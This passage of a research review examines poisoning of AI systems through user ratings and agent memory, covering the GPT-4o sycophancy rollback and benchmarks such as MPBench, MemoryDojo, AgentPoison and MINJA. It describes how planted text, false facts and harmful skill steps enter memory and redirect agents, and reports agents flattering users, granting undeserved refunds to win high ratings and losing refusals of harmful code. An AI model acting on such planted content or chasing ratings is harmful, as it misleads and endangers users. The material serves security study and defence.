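| Hillel and colleagues | Single votes (KTO) | 10% (200 votes) | Model picks false claim about an animal in 51% or 65% of questions |
| Hillel and colleagues | Single votes (KTO) | 1% (100 votes) | Model picks fake news in 73% of questions |

These percentages are not directly comparable, because the attacks had different aims and the researchers measured success differently. All the models were also far smaller than today's commercial assistants.

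### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

Honest ratings can also push a model in a harmful direction. The update that made ChatGPT sycophantic included a reward signal from users' ratings, changes to memory, and fresher data. OpenAI notes that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses, and that this probably amplified the problem.

Before the release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which use fixed sets of prompts. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product, also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company released the update because users had responded well.

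The A/B test was a poor check on this change because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data it had just added to training. If users tend to upvote agreeable replies, a model's sycophancy will improve its test results.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

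In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of two posts about the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. In the second, it said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let volunteers try some updates early. It also committed to blocking a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even if the A/B tests looked good. Both posts appeared within days of the rollback, so they can't show how well these measures worked.

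OpenAI withdrew the update before the feedback loop could repeat many times. Nobody outside the company can tell whether ratings of the sycophantic model would have made the next one worse. But the episode shows that averaging ratings over many users can't remove a preference for flattery that many of them share.

### How much does one user's vote count?

One objection to the poisoning experiments is that large providers filter, sample and combine feedback, so one user has almost no influence. OpenAI said in its first post that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in a thousand of them left a single rating in a given week, there would be 500,000 ratings. An attacker's 200 votes would be 0.04% of that total, 1/25 of the lowest share that Hillel and colleagues report testing.

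Their results suggest that dilution alone may not offer much protection, but sampling could. If the provider trained on a random 10,000 of the 500,000 ratings, only about four of the attacker's 200 would be included. To get 100 into the sample, he would need about 5,000 ratings, which he would probably have to spread over many accounts.

A provider looking for signs of such a campaign could watch for ratings that arrive in bursts or at fixed intervals, and for sudden changes in the ratings from one region, as *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends. But a patient group of real people might show none of these signs, and a popular new feature could produce a burst of honest ratings.

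Filtering the content of feedback is also difficult. Rando and Tramèr note that developers expect harmful prompts in safety data, so they can't find an attacker just by searching for such prompts. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that language models used as judges often rated a worse answer above one corrected using the user's feedback. A provider that used such a judge to vet feedback might discard the most useful part of it. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* proposes removing the comparisons that would most affect the model. This doesn't require knowing the attacker's strategy, but it can also remove honest comparisons and bias the result.

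Little is publicly known about the filters that large providers use. In its posts, OpenAI confirms that it used ratings in training and combines several signals, but it doesn't disclose how many ratings it used, how it selected them or whether it limits any one account's influence. Hillel and colleagues could not test commercial safeguards, though they say they contacted major providers about the attack. Airbnb has published more about its filter, but its raters are employees.

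The objection is therefore plausible for a lone user trying to plant a false fact in a large provider's model, though nobody outside these companies can verify it. It is less convincing for an organised group, and it hardly applies to a small company. The shop's assistant might receive only a few hundred ratings a month, and the shop would have too few left if it discarded most of them.

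## How does a false memory get into an AI agent and change what it does?

A false note in an agent's memory can take effect in the next conversation, while a false rating has no effect until the next round of training, when other people's ratings may outweigh it. The agent may have no other note on the subject to contradict the false one. An attacker doesn't need an account to plant the note, as long as the agent reads something he wrote and saves the false part.

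### From a web page to a wrong answer

Suppose a customer asks the shop's assistant about a late parcel. The assistant opens the courier's tracking page, where an attacker has added a sentence telling customers to file damage claims on a website he runs. The sentence is now in the assistant's context window (the text a language model can consider at once), along with the customer's question and the shop's instructions.

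The assistant answers the question correctly. It then updates its notes on this customer and includes the address for damage claims because it looks useful. Two weeks later the same customer reports a broken vase. The memory system searches the notes for anything about damage, finds the address and adds it to the context. The assistant then sends the customer to the attacker's site, even if the courier has since repaired its page.

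The sentence had a visible source while it was on the tracking page. Dash and colleagues give several reasons why agents lose track of where a statement came from. A language model receives all its input as one sequence of tokens, with no structural difference between instructions and data, and it can't reliably tell which source a statement came from. Agents typically store whatever the model decides to save without a further check, and current systems have no robust way to track the origin of an entry. The assistant therefore retrieves the false address as one of its own notes about the customer and relies on it like any other.

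Yang and colleagues likewise assume that the attacker alters only a tool result (here the tracking page) during one session. The attacker doesn't change the system prompt, the user's requests, the memory software or any later tool result.

An ordinary prompt injection would have worked only if it was on the page the day the customer asked about the vase. The two attacks overlap when a page contains a hidden command to save something, because the attacker is then using prompt injection to poison the memory. If the page contains only a false statement, as in this example, a detector has no command to find.

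Memory poisoning also has more chances to fail, because three things have to happen:

P(success) = P(written) × P(recalled, if written) × P(used, if recalled)

If each of the three steps has a 70% chance of succeeding, the attack works on only 34% of later requests. But as long as the note stays in memory, every related request is another chance for the attack to work. Researchers usually measure the three rates separately, and they use "attack success rate" to refer to different ones.

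### Four ways to write a memory

Dash and colleagues describe four channels through which agents write to long-term memory. The channels differ in what triggers the write and what determines its content.

The simplest way to put a memory into an agent is an explicit instruction. When a user tells the agent to remember that she is vegetarian, it stores that. But the agent may also obey a similar sentence in a document or email written by someone else. In one version of this attack, the instruction takes effect only after the user agrees to something, and answering "yes" to a question from the agent may be enough.

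In the second channel, the agent follows a standing policy in its system prompt to save information that seems relevant or important, and the model judges what qualifies. Dash and colleagues examined a version of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, that had a vague policy of this kind. An attacker doesn't need to give a command, because a plausible statement of fact can satisfy the policy. The false address for damage claims got into memory this way.

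The third channel is summarising, or compaction. When a conversation reaches a length limit, or when the session ends, the agent condenses it and stores the summary. An attacker can repeat a false claim in different words so that it looks important enough to keep. If he controls a long document, he can also influence when the conversation reaches the limit, so that his claim is still in view when the agent writes the summary.

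Some agents have a fourth channel, which turns experience into reusable procedures. After completing an unfamiliar task, recovering from an error or receiving a correction, the agent saves the steps as a "skill" for next time. If an attacker got the agent to take a harmful step during the task, such as downloading settings from the attacker's server, the skill will include that step too. The agent can save a skill without being asked and without judging any single fact worth saving.

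The effect of a false entry depends partly on which type of long-term memory it enters. An assistant that retrieves a false fact, such as the wrong address for damage claims, takes it into account but still has to decide what to do. A false experience gives the assistant a precedent to copy, such as a record that it refunded a customer without checking the order and that this worked well. A false procedure could make it send order details to an outside address with every damage claim. If the agent refines its own procedures, it may build later versions around the harmful step.

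### MPBench: two agents with the same model

Dash and colleagues built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 attack cases, to measure how well these attacks work. In each case, a user gives the agent a task involving material such as files, email, web pages or a calendar, some of which contains the attacker's text. After the session, a language model judge checks whether the agent's memory contains the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. A new session then begins with a related request, and the judge checks whether the agent's response reflects the false entry.

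The researchers tested OpenClaw and HERMES, an agent from Nous Research. Both ran on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with their default prompts and memory settings. The table gives the results to the nearest percentage point. The "behaviour changed" columns include only cases where the agent had written the false entry.

| What the attacker's text contains | OpenClaw: entry written | OpenClaw: behaviour changed | HERMES: entry written | HERMES: behaviour changed |
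|---|---|---|---|---|
| A command to save something | 18% | 44% | 43% | 86% |
| A command that waits for the user to agree | 68% | 14% | 76% | 93% |
| A claim repeated so that it enters a summary | 45% | 11% | 85% | 70% |
| A plausible false fact | 8% | 6% | 65% | 42% |
| A false record of a past success | 32% | 12% | 73% | 35% |
| A harmful step for a new procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58% | 62% |

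On average, the attacks got HERMES to write the false entry 66.67% of the time and OpenClaw 34.25% of the time. This is the study's "attack success rate", which doesn't count whether the entry had any later effect. Of the entries written, 64.70% changed later behaviour on HERMES and 17.40% did on OpenClaw. All four figures are simple averages over the types of attack. Multiplying the two rates for each type and then averaging gives the share of all attacks that changed later behaviour, which is about 43% for HERMES and 5% for OpenClaw. The agents therefore differ far more on this measure than in how often they wrote the false entry.

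On both agents, a plain command to save something reached memory less often than a false record of a past success. This could be because the model has learned to reject commands in documents but not accounts of completed work. But saved commands changed behaviour more often than saved false records, so commands still worked better overall.

### Why the more eager memory was easier to poison

HERMES saved 65% of the plausible false facts, while OpenClaw saved only 8%. Dash and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two agents handle memory. HERMES has a more permissive policy on what to save, and it starts compacting its memory at 2,200 characters, a limit an attacker's text can easily help it reach.

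The agents also differ in how they retrieve what they saved. HERMES copies its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, so a false entry is in the model's context even when it's irrelevant to the request. OpenClaw reads its memory only when the model calls a search tool. If the model doesn't search, none of the entries, true or false, have any effect.

The explanation is plausible, and using the same model in both agents rules out the most obvious alternative, a difference between models. But the comparison involves only two products, which differ in several ways. Changing one setting at a time within a single agent would show how much each setting contributes. The researchers also conclude that memory designs that make agents more useful make them easier to poison. MPBench doesn't measure how much more useful HERMES's memory is, so it can't show how much usefulness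 an operator would lose by choosing the more cautious design.

Dash and colleagues name two limitations. Other models might give different rates, and for email, Slack and web browsing, the researchers placed the attacker's text in a labelled block beside the user's request instead of having the agent fetch it with a tool. They also told the agent to treat the block as untrusted outside data. A real agent might not get this warning, which would make the attack easier, but it also might never open the attacker's page. The later requests were all on the same subject as the false entry, so the second rate doesn't apply to an average day's requests.

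### Memories that wait for the right question

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, May 2026) reports tests on a wider range of models. It calls the attack sleeper memory poisoning because the false memory stays inactive until a later request makes it relevant. The attacker controls one document that the user asks the assistant to read, but can't see the memory store and has no part in the later conversation.

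The researchers used language models to search for a single template that would work with any document and any false memory. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 saved the false memory in fewer than 5% of cases when an earlier attack hid it in an invented user review, but in more than 90% with the new template. Testing only the earlier attack would have made both models seem far less vulnerable than they were.

The injection tests covered 700 pairs of documents and false memories. In 500 pairs, the false memory, such as an invented favourite brand or health condition, was meant to influence what the assistant said. In the other 200, it was meant to change how an agent used its tools. The researchers then tested 400 of these memories in new conversations, half with related requests and half with unrelated ones.

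The table shows the rates for related requests. The "written" columns apply to assistants that control their own memory tool. In the "recalled" columns, a separate language model chose which stored memories to supply. The "used" columns count only cases in which the false memory was in the assistant's context.

| Model | Speech: written | Speech: recalled | Speech: used | Action: written | Action: recalled | Action: used |
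|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 94% | 42% | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 92% | 54% | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 91% | 69% | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 90% | 83% | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 91% | 78% | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 95% | 85% | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

(The paper also gives DeepSeek's first figure as 82.2% in an appendix.)

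Pulipaka and colleagues then combined the three stages for every model except DeepSeek. With related requests, the complete attack worked in 41% to 74% of the speech cases. In the action cases, it worked 60% to 66% of the time on four models but only 3% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. In Gemini's action cases, for example, the assistant wrote 65% of the false memories in this smaller sample, the system recalled 96.9% of those, and the agent acted on 95.2% of the recalled ones, so the complete attack worked 60% of the time.

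Claude's low figure comes almost entirely from the first stage. Claude often told the user about the hidden instruction in the document and said it would not follow it. The other models that saved nothing mostly answered the question without mentioning the attempt. But when the researchers put a false memory directly into Claude's context, Claude acted on it in 60% of the related action cases. Memories designed to steal data were also among the hardest to plant, but once they were in context, all six models acted on them more often than on any other category.

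Pulipaka and colleagues explain this by saying that false memories resemble helpful background. Personal memory is meant to store facts such as a user's illness or preferred file server, so an assistant that uses a false one appears to be doing its job. The explanation also fits the results for unrelated requests, where a false memory in context affected at most 6% of replies and 6% to 17% of agent runs.

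An unrelated request can bring up a false memory if the retrieval method is crude. One common method returns a fixed number of memories that are closest in meaning to the request. With 40 to 60 memories stored and the top five returned, this method supplied the false action memory at least 98% of the time, even for unrelated requests. When a language model selected the relevant memories instead, it supplied an unrelated action memory 13% to 18% of the time.

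The write rates also depend on the product around the model. In some systems, a separate memory manager reads the conversation and decides what to keep, so the attack must get past both the assistant and the manager. In this setup, GPT-5.5's write rate for action memories fell from 91.5% to 46.5%. GPT-5.5 also saved fewer false memories when the researchers presented documents and the memory tool in the style of Claude or Gemini. Because companies don't publish all the details of their memory systems, the researchers reconstructed some of them from leaked or inferred prompts. The percentages are therefore better evidence that the weakness is widespread than of how any one commercial product would perform. *MemPoison* (2026) likewise reports that persistent poisoning works across several memory systems and families of models.

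### Earlier attacks gave the attacker more access

The first well-known attack on agent memory required much more of the attacker. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) assumed that he could insert records directly into an agent's memory or document store and that he had access to the embedder, the program that turns each text into a list of numbers so that the agent can find texts with similar meanings. The user's request also had to contain the attacker's trigger.

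Under these conditions, the attacker can choose a trigger whose numbers lie far from those of any ordinary request. Requests containing the trigger then retrieve the poisoned records, while other requests retrieve unpoisoned ones. This works like a backdoor, but it needs no training because the hidden behaviour is in the stored records instead of the weights. Tests covered a driving agent, a question-answering agent and a medical agent. The poisoned records made up less than 0.1% of the store, but they were retrieved for 82% of triggered requests, and the full attack worked in 63%. Performance on other requests fell by less than 1%.

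The assumption that the attacker has access to the embedder may matter less than the others, because the triggers also worked with embedders the attacker couldn't access. It is less clear how the attacker would get the trigger into another person's request.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack that uses only ordinary queries and needs no direct access to the agent's memory. For example, the attacker leads a medical agent to reason that patient A's data are now under patient B, and the agent stores that reasoning as an example. When someone later asks for patient A's prescription, the agent retrieves the stored example among a few similar past cases, repeats the false link and looks up patient B.

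On agents running GPT-4 and GPT-4o, 98.2% of the attack queries produced the false reasoning that the attacker wanted stored. The agents then followed it in 76.8% of later queries about the victim. Dong and colleagues call the 76.8% the attack success rate, but it is not comparable to the 66.67% and 34.25% in MPBench, which measure only whether the false memory was written, not whether the agent followed it.

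MINJA depends on a memory shared by all users. Dong and colleagues argue that many agents have one, and that where memory isn't shared, an attacker could take over somebody's account. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) calls such attack models impractical because they require access to the memory store or the agent itself. Which view is right depends on the company's product. If the shop's assistant keeps separate notes on each customer, one customer can't use MINJA against another, but any customer could try if the assistant also learns from a common store of past cases.

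Adding honest records can make the attack less successful. When Dong and colleagues increased the honest queries from 25 to 100 and kept the attacker's number the same, attack success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on one set of hospital data, but stayed above 80% on two other datasets. None of the honest queries concerned the victim, so they didn't contradict the false link. The researchers suggest that the questions in the first dataset were short and similar for all patients, which made the false records harder to retrieve. If so, the honest records helped by being retrieved in place of the false ones.

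### Attempts and demonstrations outside the laboratory

The companies that Microsoft caught promoting themselves used links that open an AI assistant with a message already filled in that asks it to remember the company. The message looks to the assistant like the user's own. This attack uses the explicit-instruction channel, but has an advantage over the attacks in MPBench, where attackers could not write in the user's name.

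The 31 companies came from more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and legal services, and one sold security products. Microsoft traced the practice to ready-made code and website plugins, which their makers advertise as a way to "build presence in AI memory". Microsoft also warns that many of the promoted sites have comment sections or forums, and that an assistant that has saved a site as authoritative may trust whatever strangers post there.

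These are confirmed attempts. Microsoft counted distinct prompts but doesn't report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the memory or whether any recommendation changed. Its examples of harm, such as a finance director who signs a contract worth millions because of a poisoned recommendation, are hypothetical. Microsoft shows an assistant's saved memories listing a website as a trusted source after someone clicked such a link, but it invented the website for the demonstration. Microsoft also says it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour in multiple cases.

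The best evidence on commercial assistants comes from Pulipaka and colleagues, who tried their attack by hand on three public websites. ChatGPT with GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi K2.6 saved it in 22. Because the researchers picked attacks that had already worked in their main experiments, these figures show that the weakness exists in products people use, but not how often an attack would succeed. The researchers tested only whether the memory was saved, and they targeted nobody outside their team.

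Security researchers have also demonstrated memory poisoning against Google's Gemini and Amazon Bedrock, a service for building AI agents. Dash and colleagues list both among "real-world incidents", together with Microsoft's findings, but only Microsoft's case involved businesses trying to influence real users, with unknown results. In the other two, researchers were testing a product. Confirming harm would still require evidence that an assistant saved a planted memory and gave different advice because of it, and that the user suffered a loss by following that advice.

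## Does poisoned memory fade, persist or spread?

MPBench tested each false memory in a single later session, but an agent in daily use may run hundreds. A false note may fade as newer notes crowd it out, or it may keep being retrieved. It may also spread, as when the shop's assistant pays a refund because of a false note and then saves the refund as a precedent. In the most detailed test so far, poisoned memories usually lost influence as the agent did more work, but most kept some, and new copies appeared in all five memory systems.

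### Following one false entry through many tasks

Yang and colleagues built MemoryDojo to follow one piece of poisoned text from session to session. The benchmark has 155 trajectories, each a series of 3 to 60 tasks, such as creating a calendar event or comparing car rentals. The agent completes one task per session. The researchers add the attacker's text to one tool result, usually in the first session, and the agent then continues with ordinary tasks. Each session starts with a fresh context window, so the text can affect later tasks only through memory. The attacker's goals include sending $10 to a particular bank account and recommending a particular hotel.

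The researchers measure three stages. Insertion means that some version of the attacker's text, possibly reworded or shortened, is in memory after the session in which the agent read it. Retrieval means that the memory system supplies some version of that text in a later session. Behavioural reach means that, in a later session, the agent does what the attacker wanted.

For each later session t, let u<sub>t</sub> be 1 if the agent receives poison from memory and 0 if not. Let z<sub>t</sub> be 1 if the agent carries out the attacker's goal and 0 if not. Over all N later sessions in all the runs,

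retrieval rate = Σ u<sub>t</sub> / N

per-task reach = Σ z<sub>t</sub> / N

Reach per trajectory is the share of trajectories in which z<sub>t</sub> equals 1 at least once. The table shows results for an agent running on GPT-5.6-Luna, with tasks from one area of work and attack text not tuned to the memory system.

| Memory system | Poison inserted | Later tasks that retrieved it | Retrievals that led to the attacker's goal | Later tasks affected | Trajectories affected at least once |
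|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 14.5% |

Four of the systems stored the poison almost every time, so most of the difference between them arose at retrieval. A-MEM saves each session as a note and links it to related notes. Its searches can return much of the original text, including the attacker's. Memora extracts short facts but links each one to a record of the session it came from. In one run, a search selected a harmless fact but not the poisoned record, and the fact's link then brought that record in.

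Graphiti also keeps whole sessions, but its searches return only short statements about how people and things are related. In one banking run, it stored the attacker's text word for word but returned none of it. Mem0 uses a language model to extract facts from each session. This step probably removed the poison in many of the runs where none reached memory.

In Letta, unusually, the attack affected 15.3% of later tasks but only 16.7% of trajectories, so where it worked at all, it must have worked on a large share of the tasks that followed. Letta has a small core memory that the agent sees in every session, and larger stores that it searches. The agent sees poison in the core even if it doesn't match the user's request, which would explain why the attack tended either to fail completely or to keep working.

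When the memory system retrieved the poison, the attack succeeded less than a quarter of the time. This rate depends on the model as well as the memory system. In a later test with Letta and a stronger attack text, an agent running on GLM-5.3-Flash received the poison in every later task but acted on it in only 15% of them. With GPT-5.6-Luna, Letta retrieved the poison less often, but the agent acted on it 64% of the time.

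### Do copies make the attack grow?

Yang and colleagues distinguish two ways poison can return. They call it persistence when the memory system retrieves an entry it created or changed when the poison first arrived, and propagation when it retrieves an entry that was poisoned in a later session. In the shop example, the false refund note persists, and the record of the refund it caused is a propagated copy.

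With the untuned attack text, 60% to 82% of the sessions that retrieved poison received only original entries, which shows persistence. Another 13% to 32% received both original entries and newer copies, which shows persistence and propagation together, and 1% to 8% received only newer copies.

The benchmark's design probably lowers these figures. When a session ends, MemoryDojo sends the memory system the request, the agent's messages and actions, and the tool results, but not the notes the agent retrieved. The poison can therefore be copied only if it influenced what the agent said or did, or if the memory system rewrote an older entry to include it. A product that saved everything in the context window could copy the poison even when the agent ignored it.

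The researchers next had a language model rewrite the attack text for each memory system, using trial runs on separate tasks. The tuned text affected from 30% of trajectories (Graphiti) to 71% (A-MEM). The share of poisoned retrievals that included newer copies rose by 15 to 31 percentage points, depending on the system. In three of the systems, the tuned text worked less often than the untuned text in the session where the agent first read it. With Graphiti, its success rate in that session fell from 23% to 4% while the share of trajectories affected later rose, so testing only the agent's immediate response would have missed most of the danger.

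Yang and colleagues suggest that several poisoned entries reinforce one another because together they make the attacker's instruction look like an established requirement. This is plausible, but the causation may also run the other way. The agent leaves a record each time it follows the attacker's instruction, so a more effective attack text will produce more copies even if the copies have no effect. Deleting the copies partway through some runs and leaving them in others would show how much they contribute.

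In MemoryDojo's longest trajectories, which mix tasks from four areas of work, the agent did not follow the poison more often as the sessions went by. Per-task reach was lower after the 30th session following the attack than in the first ten for every system except Letta, where it stayed at about 15%. This suggests that copying did not make the attack grow, and that the feedback loop's gain was no higher than about 1. The evidence is rough, because only the longer trajectories contain late sessions.

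### Old notes can bury new poison

In these runs, the agent's memory was empty when the poison arrived. In another 31 trajectories, the researchers first filled it with an average of 48 ordinary conversations, then ran the same mixed tasks as before. They tested each trajectory with four attacker goals, for 124 runs per memory system.

| Memory system | Later tasks that retrieved poison: empty start / after history | Later tasks affected: empty start / after history | Trajectories affected at least once: empty start / after history |
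|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0% / 38.0% | 8.2% / 4.7% | 46.8% / 31.5% |
| Memora | 74.4% / 44.2% | 8.4% / 5.3% | 60.5% / 45.2% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% / 5.3% | 2.7% / 1.5% | 25.0% / 12.9% |
| Letta | 55.7% / 7.9% | 14.3% / 0% | 37.9% / 0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% / 19.4% | 6.4% / 2.6% | 32.3% / 21.8% |

The effect on individual tasks fell to about 5% or less in every system. The trajectories had about 21 later tasks on average, so Memora's 5.3% comes to roughly one successful attack per trajectory. That can still be a serious risk, because a single attack could make an agent transfer money to a thief.

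The ordinary conversations reduced the poison's effect mostly by making it less likely to be retrieved. A-MEM and Memora retrieved it much less often because memory now held many other notes they could retrieve instead. When they did retrieve it, the agent followed it about 12% of the time, about the same as before. The poisoned entry often remained in memory, and the right question could still cause it to be retrieved.

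Letta's results changed the most. Yang and colleagues suggest that the existing notes affected which new information the system promoted to its core memory, so the poison usually didn't get in. An earlier test supports this explanation. When they planted the tuned text halfway through a trajectory instead of in the first session, the share of trajectories it affected fell from 51% to 12% for Letta but hardly changed for Mem0. An assistant with a core memory may therefore be most vulnerable when it is new and knows little about its user. Zero successful attacks in 124 runs doesn't prove that Letta is safe after 48 conversations, since an attack that works 1% of the time could easily produce the same result.

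Accurate notes about other subjects only make a false note less likely to be retrieved. They don't contradict it, the way accurate training examples can contradict poisoned ones. If the shop has 48 notes about a customer's parcels and one false note about damage claims, a question about a broken vase may still retrieve the false note first.

### Skills that improve around a harmful step

A poisoned procedure could last longer than a poisoned fact because some agents revise their own procedures. Dash and colleagues describe how this could happen in HERMES, the agent that was easier to poison in their tests. When HERMES refines a saved skill, it counts every step that ran without an error as validated and builds the next version around those steps.

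Suppose the shop's assistant has a skill for damage claims with four steps: look up the order, send the details to an outside address, check the photograph and draft a reply. An attacker planted the second step. Sending the details causes no error, so each damage claim the assistant handles adds to the evidence that the skill works. A later version of the skill might wait for a confirmation from the outside address before drafting the reply. Removing the planted step would then break the skill.

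Unlike copying, this failure leaves the number of poisoned entries at one, but the entry becomes harder to remove and may apply to more tasks. It happens because running without an error is a poor test of whether a step should be there. An attacker's step can easily pass that test, since the attacker wants it to run smoothly.

Dash and colleagues did not measure this loop. MPBench runs only one later session per test, so it can't show what happens after ten or twenty revisions. Revising the skill might also remove the poison, for instance if the agent drops a step that contributes nothing to the result. To find out, researchers could plant the same poisoned step in many copies of an agent, let each copy revise the skill repeatedly, and count how many of the revised skills still contain the step.

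### Agents that copy their own mistakes

Several studies have followed memory loops over many rounds with no attacker involved. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that the more a new request resembled an old one in memory, the more the agent's output resembled the old output. They call this tendency to imitate retrieved records experience-following. It helps when the old output was right, but when the old output was wrong, the agent repeats the mistake.

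They tested three agents, usually running on GPT-4o-mini. One wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned routes for a self-driving car, and one identified attacks on a network. Each started with 100 to 180 example records. The health-records agent answered 16.9% of questions correctly using only these examples. When it also saved everything it did, its memory grew to more than 2,400 records, but its accuracy fell to 13.0%. The driving agent's success rate fell from 40.5% to 32.5%, while the network agent's hardly changed.

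Saving only correct results raised accuracy instead, to 38.9% for the health-records agent and 50.9% for the driving agent. The researchers identified correct results by comparing them with known answers, which a company usually doesn't have for new requests. A language model was a less reliable judge. It raised the health-records agent's accuracy to 31.4%, but the driving agent still did worse than with its original examples.

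Another experiment with the driving agent shows that the stored errors themselves did damage. Xiong and colleagues compared the normal agent with a version that retrieved the same past cases but saw the correct route in each one instead of its own earlier attempt. The normal agent did worse from the start. When it saved everything, the gap widened during the run, as one would expect if errors led to further errors.

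Automatic forgetting may not solve this problem. Xiong and colleagues tested a rule that deletes records the agent has rarely retrieved. It cut the health-records agent's memory from 1,012 records to 302 without lowering accuracy. But the rule would keep a poisoned note that matches common requests, because the agent would retrieve it often. Their second rule deletes records associated with poor results. It raised accuracy for all three agents when a reliable judge evaluated the results, but it lowered the network agent's accuracy from 60.7% to 53.1% when the language model was the judge.

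An error can also pass from one stored rule to the next. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. A faulty rule leads an agent to act wrongly, and the agent then derives a similar rule from the record of that action. Deleting the first rule leaves both the record and the second rule in place. Dash and colleagues' self-refining skill would be a special case, in which the new rule replaces the old one.

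In one study, agents did simulated household tasks and online shopping over ten rounds of 50 training tasks each. One version of each agent worked out guidance from its past runs, used it for the current task and then discarded it, while another stored the guidance for later. Discarding it worked better in all four comparisons. With Llama-4-Scout, the success rate on household tasks was 54.7% for the version that discarded its guidance and 26.7% for the version that stored it. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the rates were closer, at 96.0% and 92.7%.

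These results show that storing guidance can do harm, but not that errors in old rules led to errors in new ones. The agents may simply have reused bad rules. To look for errors spreading to new rules, Wang and colleagues flagged a rule if runs that retrieved it succeeded less often than runs that didn't. They then checked whether new rules that agents had derived from records of runs with a flagged rule in context were themselves flagged more often than other rules. In most of the six settings they were, in one case by 55 percentage points. But a rule may be flagged just because agents retrieve it for difficult tasks, and the researchers don't report group sizes. They say that the analysis can't establish causation.

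### When ordinary experience weakens safety

Memory can also change which requests an agent refuses. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses "misevolution" for harmful changes that an agent brings about while trying to improve itself. In one experiment, a coding agent running on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through a set of ordinary software problems three times and saved the strategies it learned. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before this exercise, and 54.4% with the saved strategies in its context. It produced working harmful code for 20.6% of requests, up from 0.6%.

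Nobody had put harmful material into the agent's memory. Shao and colleagues suspect that agents rely too heavily on past experience without reconsidering whether it applies. Telling the agent to treat memories as references and decide independently raised the refusal rate to 66.9%, well short of the original level. The figures compare the agent before and after all three rounds, so they don't show whether the refusal rate would have kept falling.

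Another of their experiments closely resembles the shop. They simulated 100 rounds of customer service by an agent that saved its past actions and their ratings, and tested it with ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

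One rewarded mistake seems to have been enough, which suggests that a customer could cause the same change on purpose by asking for an undeserved refund and rating the agent highly. The experiment covered one model in one scenario, with only ten test requests at each point, so it can't show how often this happens. The sudden change still matters because a company would have less time to notice it than the gradual decline in safety that the same researchers found in models that retrained on their own output.

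*Agent Drift* (2026) gives more precise figures for gradual decline, but they come from a simulation of 847 workflows. Drift became detectable after a median of 73 interactions. The agents' stability score fell by 0.08 points per 50 interactions at first and by 0.19 points per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. *Agent Drift* interprets this acceleration as a sign of positive feedback loops. But a simulation's rate of decline depends on its designers' assumptions, so these figures are predictions to test on deployed agents.

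### From one agent to another

Yang and colleagues measured how poison spreads within one agent's memory. Poison might also pass between agents, through shared memory or the messages they send one another. Neither MemoryDojo nor MPBench tests this, and Dash and colleagues explicitly exclude memory stores with several users.

Two results suggest that poison could spread through a shared memory. The MINJA attack let one user of an agent affect the answers that another user received. In MemoryDojo's mixed trajectories, four areas of work share a single memory. In four of the five systems, poison aimed at one area affected 3% to 6% of tasks in the other areas, compared with 18% to 38% of tasks in its own. In the fifth system, Graphiti, it affected no tasks outside its own area. If a company gave the four areas to four separate agents with a shared memory, poison that one agent stored might reach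 the other three in the same way. The rates could differ because each agent would have its own instructions and tools.

If the agents have separate memories, the poison can spread only through something that one agent writes and another reads. Whether it keeps spreading depends on how many other agents each poisoned agent poisons. As an invented example, suppose an agent writes to ten others, a fifth of its messages carry the poison, and 40% of the agents that receive the poison store it. Each poisoned agent then poisons 10 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8 others on average, and the outbreak dies out. If the agent writes to 15 others, the average is 1.2 and the outbreak grows, at least until most agents have the poison. This average is the loop gain again, measured across agents instead of rounds of training. MemoryDojo is a starting point for measuring it, because two of its attack goals are to make the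 agent send an email or a direct message. The benchmark would also need a second agent, with its own memory, to read those messages.

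## Can drift monitoring detect poisoning?

A company can't check every training example or memory entry, but it can monitor its data and its system's behavior for changes. The MITRE ATLAS mitigation "Validate AI Model" (AML.M0008) advises developers to test models for backdoor triggers and to monitor them for concept drift and training data drift, "which may indicate data tampering and poisoning".

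Drift often has innocent causes, and some poisoning causes too little drift to measure. The entry doesn't specify a test or a threshold, so how well monitoring works depends on what the company measures, what it compares the measurements with, and how large a change triggers an alarm.

### How drift detectors work

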